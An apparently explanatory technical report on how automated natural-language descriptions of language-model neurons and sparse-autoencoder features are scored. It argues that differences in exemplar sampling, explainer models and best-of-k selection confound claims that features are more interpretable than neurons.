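# Comparing the interpretability of neurons and sparse features when the describing method also changes

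## Neurons, sparse features and the scores given to their descriptions

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by taking its internal computation apart. In language models, which are networks that predict the next piece of a text, much of this work has focused on neurons, which are components the model already has, and sparse features, which researchers obtain by training a second network on the activity inside the first. A model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, and a set of sparse features can run into the millions, so nobody can inspect them one at a time. Since 2023 researchers have therefore had one language model write a short description of each unit (a neuron or a feature) in another, and have graded the descriptions automatically. Whether a higher average grade for one kind of unit is evidence that it is easier to understand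 depends on how the grades are produced.

### What a neuron is

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token that its layers update in turn. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, write the MLP as

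h = act(x W₁) W₂

Here x is the token's vector after attention. The matrix W₁ projects x into a hidden layer, typically four times as wide, act applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, and W₂ projects the result back down. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer, measured after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. Its value on a given token is a single number called its activation.

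In many newer models the hidden layer is a product of two terms, and a neuron's activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose lowest activations come in texts about Portland and Puget Sound, and whose highest come in texts that mention the eastern Sierra or the east coast. The negative and positive sides are the neuron's polarities, and each needs its own description.

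The nonlinearity in the MLP, act, is the reason to expect that a single coordinate of the hidden layer might mean something. No coordinate is special in the vectors that pass between layers, because a researcher could apply any invertible linear transformation to those vectors, undo it in the weights that follow, and get exactly the same outputs. This doesn't work in the hidden layer, because act treats each coordinate separately. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such a set of coordinates a privileged basis. It gives a network some incentive to line up meaningful properties of the text with single neurons, though they note that it doesn't guarantee this.

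### Polysemanticity and superposition

A single neuron often responds to unrelated properties of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A one-line description of it must either be a list or be so vague that it fits almost any text.

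The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Directions that are not exactly perpendicular interfere, so when one property is present, others whose directions overlap with its own seem slightly present too. If each property is rare, overlapping ones seldom occur together, and the nonlinearity can filter out some of the remaining noise.

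Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small networks. They trained one to compress five properties of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, keeps two conditions from the toy case, sparsity and a tolerance for some interference. It infers that rare properties are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less interference.

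If so, polysemanticity should vary across a model, and some evidence suggests that it does. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in which early layers held many properties in superposition, while middle layers included neurons dedicated to a single high-level property. An average over all neurons therefore mixes very different cases.

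Polysemanticity also has possible causes other than superposition. The same survey reports an argument by Lecomte and colleagues that it can arise incidentally, from regularisation and noise during training. Bricken and colleagues found it in networks trained with so few neurons active at a time that superposition could not occur. They explain the result with a model that has one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the mixed neuron. No decomposition of this neuron's activation could separate A from B, because the activation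 is the same for both. Where superposition is the cause, the single-property directions still exist and someone might find them.

### What a sparse autoencoder adds

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding those directions. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, x now stands for the vector of all neuron activations in one MLP layer on one token, and the SAE approximates it as

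x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, with fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)ᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction in activation space, each fᵢ(x) is the strength with which that direction is active on the token, b and bₑ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the fᵢ. The error term rewards a faithful copy, and the penalty drives most of the strengths to zero. One entry of the dictionary, with its direction and its strength, is a feature. (Elhage and colleagues use the same word for the properties themselves, which is one of the hopes behind the method.)

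Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The SAEs' dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 entries, and the researchers closely studied one with 4,096. They argue that its typical feature is interpretable and closer to having a single meaning than the typical neuron.

Features differ from neurons in ways that affect any comparison. A neuron is part of the model itself, whereas a feature comes from a separate training run and depends on the researcher's choices, above all the size of the dictionary and the weight of the penalty. The features reconstruct the layer's activations only approximately, so the dictionary leaves out some of what the layer does. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

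Features are also rarely active. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used SAEs with fewer than 60 features active on a token. In an SAE with about 131,000 features per layer, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. A unit's activation density, the share of tokens on which it is active, affects how some scoring methods behave.

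### From activations to a scored description

Much of the later work on automatic description builds on a method from OpenAI. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe every neuron of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model, and then grade the descriptions. In this report, "pipeline" means the whole process: the texts used, the selection among them, and the writing and grading of descriptions. One neuron, for example, received the description "days of the week".

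The pipeline starts by collecting exemplars, which are text excerpts with the unit's activations marked. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded the activation of all 307,200 neurons (48 layers of 6,400) on every token. For each neuron, they kept the five excerpts with its highest activations. In its five excerpts, the example neuron presumably fired on the names of days.

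A language model, called the explainer, then writes the description. GPT-4 received the five excerpts as a list of tokens, each paired with the neuron's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and answered with a short phrase.

The last step tested the description on texts that the explainer had not seen, because otherwise a description could score well by listing words from its own exemplars. GPT-4, now acting as the simulator, read the description and new excerpts and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) report in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that the test used ten excerpts, five with top activations and five drawn at random.

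The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations and the predicted ones. Write aₜ for the true activation on token t, sₜ for the predicted one, and ā and s̄ for their means over all the test tokens. Then

r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √( Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² · Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)² )

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true activations, and a score of 0 means that they have no linear relation to them. In an invented example, a neuron's activations for the six tokens of "We meet again on Tuesday afternoon" are 8 on "Tuesday", 4 on "afternoon" and 0 elsewhere. From the description "days of the week", the simulator predicts 10 on "Tuesday" and 0 elsewhere, so the correlation is 0.88. If the activation on "afternoon" had also been 0, the correlation would have been 1, even though the simulator predicted 10 where the true activation was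 8, because correlation ignores differences in scale.

These steps apply to features as well as neurons, because the pipeline needs one number per token and both provide it. Paulo and colleagues followed the same sequence with a feature whose exemplars include the phrases "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Their explainer described the feature as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal. They scored that description differently, by having a model use it to distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that do not.

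OpenAI's 2023 summary of its work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, but that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives an average of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10, and is the source used here for the rough figure of 0.15. Lee and colleagues reran the procedure on neurons drawn evenly from all 48 layers, with GPT-4 as explainer and a weaker simulator, and got 0.12.

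In another experiment, the OpenAI team tested directions in layer 10, which are weighted combinations of activations, instead of single neurons. They started from random directions, had GPT-4 describe each one, and then adjusted the direction so that its activations correlated better with the simulator's predictions. After repeated rounds, Atkinson and Feucht report, the directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of neurons under the original method. Units other than neurons can therefore be far easier to describe, even with the same explainer and simulator. The comparison favours the directions, though, because the team had optimised them for this score.

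### Three things a score might be about

A score of 0.15 is direct evidence only about the quality of the description. A reader may also conclude that the unit can't be described or that it is useless, but those are separate claims that the score doesn't directly test.

A good description of a unit matches the texts on which the unit activates. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A description that mentions only "stop" is too broad, because it also covers many texts on which the feature doesn't activate. A description that mentions only "stop" after "don't" is too narrow, because it misses the cases after "won't". Both errors are in the wording, and neither makes the feature itself less interpretable.

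A description can also score well but fit the neuron poorly. The "days of the week" neuron came from the group whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. When Huang and colleagues tested it on their own sentences, it did not fire on one that mentioned Thursday but did fire on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. They tested 300 neurons from that group. When a description implied that the neuron would fire, it did so 64% of the time, and the descriptions covered 50% of the texts on which the neurons fired. Within this group, the simulation score had almost no correlation with their stricter measure (−0.1). The simulation score is based on ten test excerpts, half of them chosen because the neuron fires strongly there, and these seldom include the near misses that would show a description to be imprecise.

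It is harder to establish how well the best possible description of a unit would score. Let S(u, d) be the score of description d for unit u. A pipeline reports S only for the description its explainer wrote. The unit's describability is the maximum of S over all descriptions of reasonable length, which nobody observes. The reported score can be far below that maximum. Choi and colleagues give five machine-written descriptions of one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all produced from its top exemplars. "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scores 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scores 0.86. Someone who had seen only the first description would have judged the neuron uninterpretable.

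Lee and colleagues attribute the low scores of 2023 to two causes: some neurons have no simple function, and the method misses functions that do exist. OpenAI adds that a neuron may represent a single concept for which people have no word. An average score cannot show how much each cause contributes. But the claim that features are more interpretable than neurons is usually about the units themselves, and so about the highest score that any description of them could get.

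A high score does not show that a description is useful. OpenAI concedes in its summary that most of the well-explained neurons are not very interesting. It also gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might advance a count of sentences, and the description "periods" would score equally well either way. Huang and colleagues similarly distinguish information that a neuron encodes from information that the model uses. They swapped a neuron's activation between two inputs to test whether the model's output changed as the description implied, and found little or no causal effect, even for the most confident descriptions.

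Conversely, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. A low score on input texts would understate how useful that feature is for steering the model. Bricken and colleagues give three criteria for a useful decomposition: people can interpret when each feature is active, they can interpret its downstream effects, and the features together account for a significant part of what the layer does. The simulation score addresses only the first criterion.

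### When the unit and the pipeline change together

Two variables are confounded when they vary together in the data, so that an observed difference could come from either. Suppose one team scores neurons with one pipeline and another team scores sparse features with a pipeline that uses different texts, a different explainer or a different scorer. The difference between the two average scores could be due to the kind of unit, the pipeline or both, and scoring more units in the same two ways would not separate their effects.

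Feldhus and Kopf use the word for a narrower problem within one pipeline. Because the simulator is an opaque language model, a high score may reflect a good description or a simulator that is good at guessing patterns. Using the same simulator for neurons and features removes much of this uncertainty from a comparison, provided that it simulates both equally well.

The effect of a changed pipeline is easiest to see with all four combinations in view. The numbers in this table are invented.

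| | Neurons | Features | Lead of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pipeline | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Newer pipeline | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Suppose a team scores only neurons with the newer pipeline and compares their score of 0.55 with the published score of 0.35 for features in the older pipeline. Neurons appear to lead by 0.20, even though features score higher than neurons within each pipeline. Neurons trailed features by 0.20 in the older pipeline, but moving to the newer one raises the neuron score by 0.40, which produces the apparent lead.

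The team could not have worked this out from the two averages it had. If the missing cells held 0.45 for neurons in the older pipeline and 0.45 for features in the newer one, neurons would lead by 0.10 in both pipelines, and the difference between the two published averages would still be 0.20. Those averages are therefore consistent with either features or neurons being easier to describe.

Real scores have changed by similar amounts even when the units were neurons both times. Neurons in one layer of GPT-2 XL averaged 0.147 in 2023. In October 2024, Choi and colleagues reported an average of 0.61 for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that people had also described by hand. They used a different explainer, different texts and a simulator trained for the task. The model under study was also different, so the rise of more than 0.4 can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

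In the table, the newer pipeline adds 0.40 to the neurons' score but only 0.25 to the features', so the features' lead shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05. A better explainer may be finding patterns in neurons that the older one missed, while features had less left to find. The newer test texts may also be easier in a way that helps neurons more. In either case, the size of the lead depends on the pipeline, so a figure for it means little unless the pipeline is named.

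## Which units are sampled and which texts the explainer sees

Before the explainer writes anything, researchers choose which units to test and which texts to show it for each unit. They can treat neurons and features differently in either choice, even if they use the same explainer and scorer for both.

### One neuron, two things to describe

Llama-3.1-8B has gated MLPs, in which every neuron multiplies two readings of the same input. Write x for the token's vector as it enters the MLP, and w_gate and w_in for the neuron's two sets of input weights. Its activation is

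a = SiLU(g) · u, with g = w_gate · x, u = w_in · x and SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

SiLU(g) is almost equal to g when g is large, and almost zero when g is far below zero. The gate g therefore controls whether the activation can be large, and u determines its sign when g is positive. For g = 4, the activation is 11.8 if u = 3 and −11.8 if u = −3. For g = −4 and u = 3, it is only −0.2.

In GPT-2 XL, the model in OpenAI's 2023 work, a neuron's activation is the output of the nonlinearity, with no second factor multiplying it. That output never falls below about −0.17, so a pipeline that looks only for high activations misses little. In Llama, where activations can also be strongly negative, the same pipeline would ignore the negative ones.

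*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) illustrates positive and negative activations with a hypothetical neuron. Its gate weights detect that a verb is likely to come next, and its other weights detect whether the word "review" is likely or unlikely to come next. When a verb is likely, the neuron's activation is strongly positive if "review" is likely and strongly negative if "review" is unlikely.

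The two signs also belong to different directions in the input. When g is well above zero, SiLU(g) is nearly g, and

a ≈ g u = ¼ [ (u + g)² − (u − g)² ]

A strongly positive activation thus needs an x with a large component along w_in + w_gate, and a strongly negative one needs a large component along w_in − w_gate. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that these directions are roughly perpendicular and counts each gated neuron as two units, one per sign. An SAE feature is one unit because ReLU or a similar function keeps its activation at zero or above.

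Choi and colleagues wrote separate descriptions for the two polarities of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which makes 917,504 units. Their averages for each layer cover both polarities. For their comparison with human descriptions, they picked one polarity at random for each of 100 neurons. Both procedures are fair to the neurons. Keeping only the better-scoring polarity of each neuron would raise the neurons' average without improving any description, and features have only one polarity, so their average couldn't be raised the same way. Ranking texts by absolute activation would instead put neurons at a disadvantage. For the neuron that responds to Puget Sound at one end and the east coast at the other, the exemplars would mix the two.

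### Site, depth and dictionary size

Neurons exist only in the MLP's hidden layer. Researchers can train an SAE there, as Bricken and colleagues did, or on the MLP's output or the residual stream. The residual stream is the running vector that every block reads from and adds to, so it contains the outputs of the attention blocks and of all earlier layers. Comparing MLP neurons with residual-stream features therefore changes the site as well as the kind of unit.

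The site where the SAE is trained seems to have little effect on the scores. Paulo and colleagues scored features by detection, in which a model uses the description to judge whether a text activates the feature, and by fuzzing, in which it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it. A random description scores about 0.51 on either. For Llama 3.1 8B, their SAE on the MLP output had a median score of 0.79 on both, and their SAE on the residual stream had medians of 0.83 on detection and 0.81 on fuzzing.

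Scores also vary with depth, perhaps differently for neurons and features. Choi and colleagues found that the average score of Llama's neurons falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises again. In layers 14 to 18 and in the last two layers, the distribution of scores has two peaks, so few neurons score near the mean. For features in Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found lower scores in the first few layers and roughly constant scores after that. The contrast is only suggestive because the models and scoring methods differ, but a comparison that drew all its units from around layer 11 could easily sample neurons where their scores are lowest.

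Researchers can choose the size of a feature dictionary, but a model's set of neurons is fixed. On Gemma 2 9B, moving from about 16,000 features to about 131,000 raised the median score from 0.70 to 0.74 on detection and from 0.73 to 0.76 on fuzzing. A researcher can therefore try several dictionaries and report the best.

### Activation density and thresholds

SiLU(g) is zero only when g is zero, so a gated neuron has a nonzero activation on practically every token. Most of these activations are tiny, but if they all count, the neuron's activation density is close to 100%. It then has no "non-activating" texts, which detection needs, and a random sample of its activating texts is just a random sample of text.

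The usual remedy is to keep only the most active neurons on each token and set the rest to zero. Paulo and colleagues kept the top 32 or the top 256, which made neurons easier to describe, but still much harder than SAE features. If they selected from one layer of 14,336 neurons, a neuron is active on an average of 0.22% of tokens with the top 32 and 1.8% with the top 256. In a dictionary of 131,072 features with 50 active on each token, a feature is active on an average of 0.04% of tokens, so even with the top 32, neurons are active nearly six times as often.

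Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether the discarded activations matter to the model by keeping only the top k neurons in each layer, counting positive and negative activations separately, and comparing the result with transcoders. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that uses a sparse dictionary to predict an MLP's output from its input. On Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons alone badly distorted the model's predictions. Adding a trained linear map to the pruned output brought the predictions closer to the original model's than the transcoders did, although the transcoders still reconstructed the MLP's output better. The trained map accounts for part of this improvement, so the result doesn't show that the weak activations are noise. The researchers recommend a k of around 64 when using neurons as a baseline.

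The same work indicates how much of the difference between a neuron and a feature comes from the threshold for firing. Some transcoder features have weights that closely match those of a single neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, such a feature typically fires about a third as often as its neuron (the median ratio is 0.34), on a subset of the texts that activate the neuron. The feature omits many of the neuron's weaker activations, which alone makes its texts more uniform when an explainer samples from the full range.

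### Features that hardly ever fire

At the other extreme, some features fire too rarely to describe. Paulo and colleagues recorded activations over 10 million tokens and found that the number of Gemma 2 9B features that fired fewer than 200 times, or on less than one token in 50,000, depended heavily on the texts.

| Dictionary | Text sample | Length of context | Under 200 activations | None at all |
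|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 features | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | 30% | 15% |
| 131,000 features | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 tokens | not given | 5% |
| 131,000 features | The Pile | 256 tokens | 15% | 1% |
| 16,000 features | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | about 10% | not given |

RedPajama-v2 and the Pile are large public text collections. The Pile is closer to the SAE's training data, and 1,024 tokens is the length used in training. Most of the features that seem dead on short excerpts from a collection less similar to the training data do activate when the texts change.

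A feature that never fires has no exemplars, so it drops out of any average, and a rare one may too. In their main tests, Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer 40 activating texts and scored the description on another 100, so a feature with only 60 activations can't supply enough texts. In experiments on the features' effects on the model's output, they excluded features with fewer than 200 activations. Neurons never drop out in this way, so a comparison can set all the neurons against only the more active features in a dictionary.

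It is unclear whether this helps or hurts the features. A rare feature may be very specific and easy to describe, or the SAE may have had too few examples to learn it well. The median detection score was 0.76 with the Pile and 0.74 with RedPajama-v2, so the additional features that fire on the Pile don't seem to lower the median, if the tested sample included some of them.

### Two ways to choose exemplars

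Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce selected the texts that activated each neuron most strongly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a chat model trained mostly on web text, so they combined LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains one million conversations with chatbots, with 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a web collection. They cut the web text into pieces of 65 tokens and put Llama's standard chat opening before each one, so that the model processed it as a user's message. They then divided all the data into three equal splits, for writing descriptions, selecting among them and final testing. They ranked pieces by their single highest activation, separately for each polarity. The explainer received 10 to 20 of the top pieces at a time, with the most active tokens marked.

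These exemplars come from so far out in the tail that the explainer sees almost nothing of what the neuron does on ordinary text. How far out depends on how much of the corpus the researchers used. If they used all ten billion tokens, there are about 154 million pieces of 65 tokens, each split has a third of those (about 51 million), and the top 20 are about one piece in 2.5 million. But the researchers also report that the splits contain equal numbers of FineWeb and chat sequences. If that means one web piece for every chat, the million chats limit the corpus to about 2 million pieces, each split has about 670,000, and the top 20 are one in 33,000.

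Thresholding doesn't change this much. Keeping only the top 50 of the 28,672 signed neurons in a Llama layer at each token would leave each one active on 0.17% of tokens on average. In a split of 3.3 billion tokens, that is about 5.8 million activations per signed neuron. The explainer would see the top 20 exemplars, whose peaks make up about one in 290,000 of those activations.

Paulo and colleagues used a much smaller sample, 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, and drew from more of it. They showed the explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. They chose the excerpts in one of three ways: from the top activations only, at random from all activating texts, or by stratified sampling, which divides the activation range into quantiles with equal numbers of activating texts and takes the same number of excerpts from each. A feature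 that depends on a longer stretch of text will look arbitrary in such short excerpts.

The size of the corpus affects how extreme the "top" activations are. The Transluce corpus of ten million tokens makes 312,500 excerpts of 32 tokens, so the top 40 are about one in 7,800. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens, as the source for one SAE feature's dashboard. The top 20 there are about one in 1,200. Comparing a neuron's exemplars from the Transluce corpus with a feature's exemplars from that dashboard would therefore compare different parts of the two distributions, even though both sets would be labeled "top activations".

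The number of exemplars matters less. When Paulo and colleagues raised it from 10 to 40, the median detection score rose from 0.71 to 0.74, and at 60 it was 0.73.

### What happens when only the sampling changes

To isolate the effect of exemplar selection, Paulo and colleagues kept the features, explainer and scorer fixed and varied only how they picked the 40 texts. They used more than 500 features from the 131,000-feature SAE on Gemma 2 9B's residual stream. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct wrote and scored the descriptions. The activating test texts came in equal numbers from each tenth of the activation range. A third scoring method, embedding, used a small model to rank texts by their similarity to the description. The medians were as follows.

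| Exemplars | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random from all activating texts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Stratified by quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The differences are modest. Within each of the first three rows, the medians differ by at most 0.04, while the middle half of the features spans about 0.2. Embedding reverses the order, perhaps because a short description of a topic resembles the texts about it more than a broad description does.

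Breaking down the results by activation strength makes the pattern clearer. Descriptions from top exemplars were the best at rejecting texts that don't activate the feature, but worse at recognising texts that do, especially those with the weakest activations. Descriptions from the wider samples also lost accuracy on the weakest activations, but less of it. Top exemplars therefore give more specific descriptions that cover less of what the feature responds to.

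For example, the explainer was given the top exemplars for one feature and described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. When given a sample from the whole activation range, it added colloquial words such as "buff" and the name Buffy. The broader description scored 0.93 on detection and the narrower one 0.74. The feature seems to respond to a string of letters as much as to a concept, and the top exemplars happened to include only examples of the concept.

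The wider, random sample can also mislead the explainer, so no sampling method is best for every feature, even within one dictionary. The explainer saw a second feature's top exemplars and produced a description of food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on detection. When it saw random exemplars instead, it produced a vague statement about tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, hardly better than chance. The weak activations obscured a pattern that was clear among the strong ones.

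EleutherAI, which ran this experiment, had reported a similar result in July 2024 for SAEs on GPT-2 and a Llama model. It tried the top 10, 20 or 40 exemplars, samples from the top 200, samples from all activating texts, and a half-and-half mixture. Descriptions based on only the top exemplars were again too narrow. Both experiments changed the sampling for features only, so neither measured how much neurons would gain or lose.

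### Why top exemplars may favour neurons

The way top exemplars are selected gives reason to think that neurons gain more from them than features do. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on texts about chess, which make up one text in 100,000, and moderately on lists of prices, which make up one in 100. A split of 51 million texts then contains about 510 chess texts and 510,000 price lists. All 20 top exemplars are about chess, so the explainer writes "chess". If the strongest texts from another split also dominate the test, this description scores very well, even though chess accounts for only 0.1% of the texts to which the neuron responds.

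About 96% of random samples of 40 activating texts would contain only price lists, so the explainer would see no chess texts. Stratified sampling by tenths wouldn't help much, because price lists also fill nearly all of the top tenth. For a neuron like this, each method finds one real meaning and misses the other, but only the top exemplars make the neuron appear to have a single clean meaning.

If a sparse feature has the same meaning at all strengths, the choice of exemplars makes little difference to its description. The choice also matters less for features that rarely activate. If a feature has only 200 activations in the sample, its top 40 texts contain at least a fifth of them, so top and random exemplars overlap considerably. They hardly overlap for a neuron that is active on every token.

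In gated neurons, weak activations can also differ from strong ones because of the shape of SiLU. SiLU dips slightly below zero for moderately negative gates, reaching −0.28 at about g = −1.3. If u = −5, the activation at that point is +1.4. A weakly positive activation can therefore come from a text where both g and u are negative, while a strongly positive one requires both to be positive. Gerstner and Schütze note that researchers often treat SiLU as if it were ReLU, and that some neurons clearly depart from this. An SAE feature with a ReLU cannot produce a positive activation from a negative input in this way.

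Several studies have found that a neuron's meaning changes with its activation strength. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compares texts from the bottom, middle and top of the activation ranges of individual language-model neurons, and reports shifts from one subject to another. Similar findings appeared earlier in work on image models. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) found that its descriptions fitted the 0.1% of images with the highest activations quite well, but that the top 1% and 5% included rather different concepts. It attributes this partly to the image collection, which had so few pictures of each high-level concept that the true examples ran out. This explanation doesn't involve polysemanticity, and the same could happen with a rare subject in a text corpus. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) also studies image models, and its main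 hypothesis is that a neuron's concept changes with activation level.

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the closest test of the comparison itself. They measured how easily a judge can tell a unit's activating texts from those of other units, using layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and splitting the neurons by sign. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the texts came from the top of the activation range. Both did worse with texts from across the range, and neurons lost noticeably more, as the inference predicts. But the test used a transcoder instead of an SAE, covered a single layer, and involved no written descriptions, so the size of the effect on description scores remains unmeasured.

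A neuron's top exemplars sometimes show more than one of its meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts from a neuron's high-activation texts and has language models split the resulting explanations into separate meanings, which is useful only if the strongest texts sometimes reflect different meanings.

A neuron adds its output weights to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, so a strong activation changes more of what follows. This is a fair reason to ignore values near zero, but it doesn't justify using only top exemplars, which are one text in thousands or millions. Choi and colleagues themselves report "bible" neurons that are active on texts with no connection to the Bible. They also found that model behaviour sometimes depended on activations below the range their exemplars covered. In those cases, the descriptions might not fit the texts a user wanted to explain.

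## How much the explainer changes the score

Two explainers can read the same excerpts and write descriptions of very different quality, so every score depends partly on the explainer. The most detailed evidence is on neurons, from Choi and colleagues at Transluce, who changed one part of their method at a time while keeping the neurons fixed.

### From one description to the best of many

Choi and colleagues first used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the explainer. Each prompt contained a neuron's top exemplars and one few-shot example, a worked case with its correct answer. They took this example from 19 "neuron puzzles" with known answers that came with OpenAI's 2023 work.

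They then used best-of-k sampling. For each polarity of a neuron, they sampled k descriptions, changing the exemplars and the worked example each time to make the descriptions differ. A simulator scored each description on 25 excerpts from the second split of the corpus (the 20 with the highest activations and 5 chosen at random), and the researchers kept the description with the highest score. The simulator was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned first on randomly chosen descriptions and then on those that its first version had ranked highest.

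The next step was distillation, which trains a model to produce directly what a search would find with more computation. For 2,000 neurons, Choi and colleagues sampled 50 descriptions per polarity, kept the best, and trained GPT-4o-mini to write that description from the exemplars. They used the distilled model to write 25 descriptions for each polarity of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and published the best ones. Finally, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself as an explainer, using published descriptions of 8,000 neurons. It scored slightly higher than the distilled GPT-4o-mini, but the public database still contains the GPT-4o-mini descriptions because the team could produce those faster.

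Best-of-k sampling raises the average score even if the explainer gets no better at writing descriptions. For the neuron that responds to word fragments such as "stab" and "LAB", the five sampled descriptions scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. On average, one picked at random scores 0.25, the better of two scores 0.45, and the best of three scores 0.61. The best of all five scores 0.86.

That neuron is an extreme case, and the gain from choosing the best description depends on how much a unit's descriptions differ in score. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of 25 is on average about 1.97σ above the mean. The gain is about 0.20 if σ is 0.10 and 0.04 if σ is 0.02. A comparison that uses the best of 25 descriptions for neurons and a single description for features therefore gives neurons an advantage that comes only from trying more descriptions.

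A description could also win by luck on its 25 test excerpts. Choi and colleagues checked this by rescoring the winning descriptions for 100 neurons on the third split of the corpus. The new scores differed from the original ones by 0.04 on average, so luck seems to explain little of the gain.

### The effect of each change on the same neurons

With the undistilled GPT-4o-mini and 2,000 neurons, the average score of the best description followed a power law in k with an upper limit. Such a curve has the form

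S(k) ≈ S∞ − b k^(−c)

where S∞ is the limit and b and c are positive constants. The researchers fitted the curve to values of k up to 25, and it predicted the averages for 26 to 50. Most of the improvement came from the first few additional descriptions.

Distillation raised the whole curve of score against number of samples. Fifty samples from the distilled model scored as well as about 150 from the undistilled one, although the 150 appears to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. The distilled model also had a higher limit, S∞, which suggests that it writes some descriptions the original would almost never produce.

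Adding more worked examples to the explainer's prompt and asking it to reason step by step before answering (chain of thought) were both meant to help, but they lowered the scores. At every k, multiple worked examples gave worse results than a single one. Choi and colleagues suspect that both changes make the k descriptions more alike, which leaves less variety to select from. They acknowledge that this can't explain why extra examples also hurt when k is 1.

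The format of the exemplars also affected the scores. Highlighting the active tokens gave higher scores than OpenAI's list of tokens and activations, which breaks up the text. This test was biased toward highlighting because the simulator had learned from descriptions written with that format, but highlighting still scored higher when the researchers repeated the test on 100 neurons with a simulator that had no special training. Even the descriptions from the older format scored above the 2023 average of about 0.15, so the format can explain only part of the rise since then.

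The measured benefit of distillation is harder to interpret because the same simulator chose the descriptions that the distilled model learned to imitate and then measured the improvement. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator may pick up links between wording and activations that make no sense to a person. An explainer trained on the simulator's chosen descriptions could learn to exploit those links.

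### Changing the explainer for sparse features

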